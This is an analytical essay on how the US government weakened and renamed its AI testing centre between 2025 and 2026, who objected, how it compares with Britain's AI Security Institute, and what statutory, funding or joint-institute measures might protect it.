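The US government could probably close its AI testing centre despite many objections, because hardly any of the objectors can block the decision. So far it has weakened the centre but let it continue testing. Since 2025 the government has renamed the centre twice and restricted what the centre publishes, and it has lost two directors in four months. AI safety work is research, testing and standards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, charities and other governments also fund some of it, but they could not replace everything a government tester does.

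### One centre under three names

Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit in Britain. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress passed no law to create it. The EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute* gives its first budget as $10 million. According to NIST news items, in 2024 the institute tested AI models with its British counterpart and joined an international network of similar bodies.

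In June 2025 Donald Trump's administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list the centre's five aims: to spread AI through the American economy, help American AI succeed abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries.

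Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) had said these agreements covered tests before and after a model's release. Transformer's sources said the testing continued.

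On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

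By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

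The fullest account of the centre's condition is the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November 2026). It describes a tiny division with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre had no permanent director, the head of NIST was filling in, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

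### Weakened and redirected, but not ended

The centre still publishes some work. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. A NIST news list from mid-November includes new advice from the centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. Since these publications are assessments of Chinese models and general guidance, the public has mainly lost the centre's findings about American models, which are the ones most Americans use.

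The centre has been weakened and redirected, but not ended. In deLeon's terms, the organisation survives, and so does the function of testing AI for dangerous abilities, although part of it has moved to the intelligence agencies. The policy of letting the public see the results has changed. The centre no longer has "safety" in its name, but it still does safety work, because its current mission includes testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

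If the centre closes next year, a later reader might date its end to 2025 or 2026. For now, it resembles the agencies in Birchall's account that survive precariously because nobody powerful would gain much by ending them.

### Who objected, and by what means

AP dates the questions from Congress to August 2026, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already written to the White House on 26 June (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He asked it to let the centre keep working and, as far as possible, publishing. He said the centre's findings helped American researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models, but he didn't mention jobs in North Carolina.

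On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the government to explain its wider approach to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their complaint that the approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable". Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent the commerce secretary a letter about the centre itself (Khanna, 2026). He asked why the centre kept losing directors, why the department had removed the testing agreements from its website and why officials had blocked reports. He was especially concerned that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI plan had told it to study. He asked for answers by 1 September.

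By then OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Policy groups also objected. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that officials should explain such decisions in public but were not doing so. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing was for if companies were also setting up their own evaluations.

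Protect Democracy Project requested the text of the government's new voluntary framework for reviewing models before release in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), and then sued. The administration agreed to a settlement over the documents in September, but in early November it declined to hand over the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Between the settlement and the refusal, Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) described another round of questions from Congress.

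Resistance came from both political parties, a large company and several campaign groups, and consisted almost entirely of letters, interviews and requests for documents. Officials can ignore letters and interviews. The law requires an agency to answer a request for documents, and a court can enforce that, but disclosure would not protect the centre's budget or its freedom to publish. The objections may have had some effect, since the centre published reports after Budd wrote, but officials could already have planned those reports.

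### Might the White House make the centre stronger?

Some people told AP that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CNA reported that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

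Events that summer give this reading some support. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre apparently tested one of them, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, in which the centre's evaluations seem to have counted for little. Even an independent tester is of limited use if its findings do not reach the people making the decision.

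Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or suppress a finding that embarrassed the president or a friendly company. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because supporters are concerned with the centre's influence inside the government and critics with what the public can learn. The move could increase that influence while leaving the public less informed. By early December there was no sign of the extra money, and the centre had no permanent director who might have argued for it.

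### Britain's AI Security Institute

The example of Britain's institute, UK AISI, suggests that closeness to political leaders need not be harmful. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes, and in July 2026 it set out its test results for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model in a report on trends in advanced AI.

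| | US centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Current name | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
| Money per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Law establishing it | None | None |
| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Published tests since June 2026 | Of Chinese models | Of several models |

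The British figure is an estimate from two ratios. AP puts the centre's funding at "one-eighth" of the institute's, so $10 million for the centre implies about $80 million for the institute. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding, which implies a little under $90 million, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the centre's total. The institute also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

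The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, said in 2024 that the government would make it a separate body by law. As of July 2026, it still had no direct regulatory powers. A minister could therefore close it without Parliament's approval, so its legal position is no safer than the American centre's.

The UK also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. The American renaming four months later looked similar, so a change of name is a poor guide to a safety body's future funding.

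The institute has useful defenders. Other departments rely on its work, and OpenAI and Anthropic both credited it in 2026 with finding weaknesses in their models. Neither company's report listed any weakness found by the American centre. Labour kept the institute when it took office in July 2024, although within weeks it cancelled £1.3 billion of the Conservatives' computing projects. Ministers have evidently wanted to keep the institute, but nobody has seriously tried to close it, so its survival is weak evidence that its defenders could stop a minister who did try.

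### Is safety work easier to end than capability development?

A government could plausibly end AI safety work without resistance. Enormous companies back capability development, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more. The American centre is small and has few contractors, and no factory or district depends on it. It is also only three years old, an age when agencies seem most at risk. If it succeeds, it will prevent accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to show to voters.

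Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest as much in about seven minutes as the centre receives in a year. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge 500 times as large as the centre's budget, made in a year when the White House expected total research funding to fall. The Commerce Department itself announced $874 million in incentives under the law that subsidises chip manufacturing, according to the NIST news list. Each award gives a company, and usually a town, a reason to defend the spending.

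A comparison with the Pentagon's weapons-testing office helps to show which of the supposed weaknesses matter. Congress created the office in 1983 to test weapons independently of the people who buy them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that a memo from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth led to cuts of about 74 per cent in its staff and nearly 80 per cent in its budget. The office then took its reports off its public website, although the law requires it to publish them. The Pentagon said that foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. Meanwhile, the Pentagon asked for a record budget for 2027.

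The weapons testing office was forty years old and had a statutory basis, yet it lost more than the AI centre has. So the centre's youth and lack of a statute cannot fully explain its losses. Both bodies have small staffs, and their work can produce bad news about projects with far more powerful supporters. One critic told Military Times he found the timing of the cuts to the testing office suspicious, because honest tests might go badly for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. This is only one comparison, and the same administration cut many other offices.

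The government also cut public research unrelated to safety, including thousands of science grants, and requested less money for research mainly about AI. Public capability work can therefore be easy to cut too. Much of the apparent difference in how easily safety and capability work can be cut comes from who pays for them. Companies fund most capability development, so the government cannot cancel it by changing a budget, while a public tester depends entirely on government funding.

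Some difference would remain even if companies paid for both. A company can sell a more reliable model as well as a more capable one, so it has good commercial reasons to fund some safety work. But a test that delays a profitable release costs the company money, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. Companies are likely to underfund tests like this, which are the ones where a public tester is most useful.

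### Companies that want a public tester

Several AI companies want the centre to continue, and the argument from smallness leaves them out. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in 2026, and OpenAI asked for more funding for it. These companies have no local jobs at stake in the centre, but they have plenty of money and access to politicians, which the researchers who lost science grants lacked.

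A company may want a government test because customers trust it more than the company's own. It may also prefer dealing with technical staff who follow known procedures to facing the improvised decisions of summer 2026. That summer, the administration made Anthropic cut off foreign users, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators similarly warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

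This support might not last if the centre became more powerful. At present a company can use a good result and ignore a bad one. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. The companies' lobbying on this bill will be better evidence of what sort of tester they want than their voluntary agreements are.

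Companies supported the centre, but its budget stayed at $10 million. The White House may not have listened, or the companies may not have pressed very hard. A company with many requests to make of a government will probably not use much of its influence on the centre.

The public may be a better source of support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so their committee chairs will be able to demand documents they have so far only requested.

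### What other funders could take over

A large charity could easily afford ten million dollars a year, and private groups already test AI models. Several companies also signed an agreement with Trump in September to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026. A committee overseeing this should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report.

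But AP points out that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. Safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to pay and accredit evaluators. That would deal with the conflict of interest, provided the body's own funding came without conditions.

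It would not give evaluators access to government secrets. If a model suggests a way round a difficult step in making a weapon, a tester needs to know whether the suggestion would work and whether it is already public to judge how dangerous it is. For some weapons, that information is classified, and a charity cannot give its staff a security clearance. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the bill on mandatory reviews, argues that outside testers lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace the government. Private groups also cannot draw on intelligence about what foreign states or criminals are trying to do with AI.

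The American government could close CAISSI and still keep this function, however. The centre's mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies, while the June order gave the classified cyber tests to others. If the centre closed, the NSA would still know what models could do, but the country would lose a public body that can consult people with access to secrets, talk openly to outside researchers and publish what is safe to publish. An intelligence agency is badly suited to that role, and a charity could do only the work that doesn't involve secrets.

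Britain's institute is the closest thing to a replacement, since it has government backing, links to British intelligence and more money. It could keep testing American models as long as American companies let it. But it cannot write official American guidelines or advise American agencies on what to buy, and it sees American secrets only when Washington shares them.

### A law of its own

The most obvious protection is a law establishing the centre, so that no president could abolish it by order. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and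 proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million.

An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but provides none itself. For 2026 Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre. If the law uses those words, it sets a maximum but no minimum, so the department can spend less on the centre and more on NIST's other work.

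Lewis found that agencies created by law tend to last longer, so a statute is probably worth having, but it requires political concessions. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a larger bill that would give the centre $100 million a year but also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought the override too broad. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Republicans still hoped in late November to pass AI legislation with that level of funding before the new Congress meets on 3 January. By then Trahan was rewriting another bill she had sponsored with Obernolte so that it would override only weaker state laws, and she might go ahead without him. Supporters of safety work could end up with a stronger federal centre but fewer state rules, which some of them would consider a bad trade.

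A detailed statute could also limit the centre to the risks that legislators understood in 2026. It might protect the organisation but not its work, as happened with the Pentagon's testers. A legal duty to publish helps only if a court or committee will enforce it.

### Money for several years

Congress could instead appropriate money that stays available for several years. If each decision on funding has a probability *q* of going against the centre, and each grant lasts *n* years, the chance that funding continues for *T* years is

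(1 − *q*)^(*T*/*n*)

If *q* is 10 per cent, a centre funded annually has a 53 per cent chance of keeping its funding for six years, because it must win six decisions. With three-year grants it must win only two, and the chance is 81 per cent. Longer grants would also make a pocket rescission harder, since that tactic works only when money is about to expire.

The advantage depends on *q* staying the same. A three-year grant is a larger sum, and legislators might examine it more sceptically. If the risk at each decision rose to about 27 per cent, the centre would be no better off than with annual funding. Congress would also give up some control. A centre that did poor work or became too friendly with the companies could continue for years before Congress had to vote on it, which is a real drawback when AI changes so quickly.

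### A joint institute

The United States and Britain could pay for some of the testing together. They already cooperate under a memorandum of understanding, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows that their staff can produce a joint report within days or weeks of a model's release. But a memorandum is easy to abandon, as France showed when it left the AFVG aircraft project. The two governments would need an agreement more like the Concorde treaty to make leaving expensive.

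To run a joint institute, the British and American governments would have to agree on what to test, who may see the results and when to publish them. Each would have to trust the other with secrets about its companies and its defences. The American centre also has instructions to guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, which could put it at odds with a British partner whose government wanted stricter rules. A badly designed joint institute might be very hard to close and not much use.

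Looser cooperation avoids most of these drawbacks, but it could make the American centre easier to end. The RAF's senior officers became less attached to TSR-2 once they could buy the F-111. Similarly, an American official looking for savings could point out that the British were already testing the same models.
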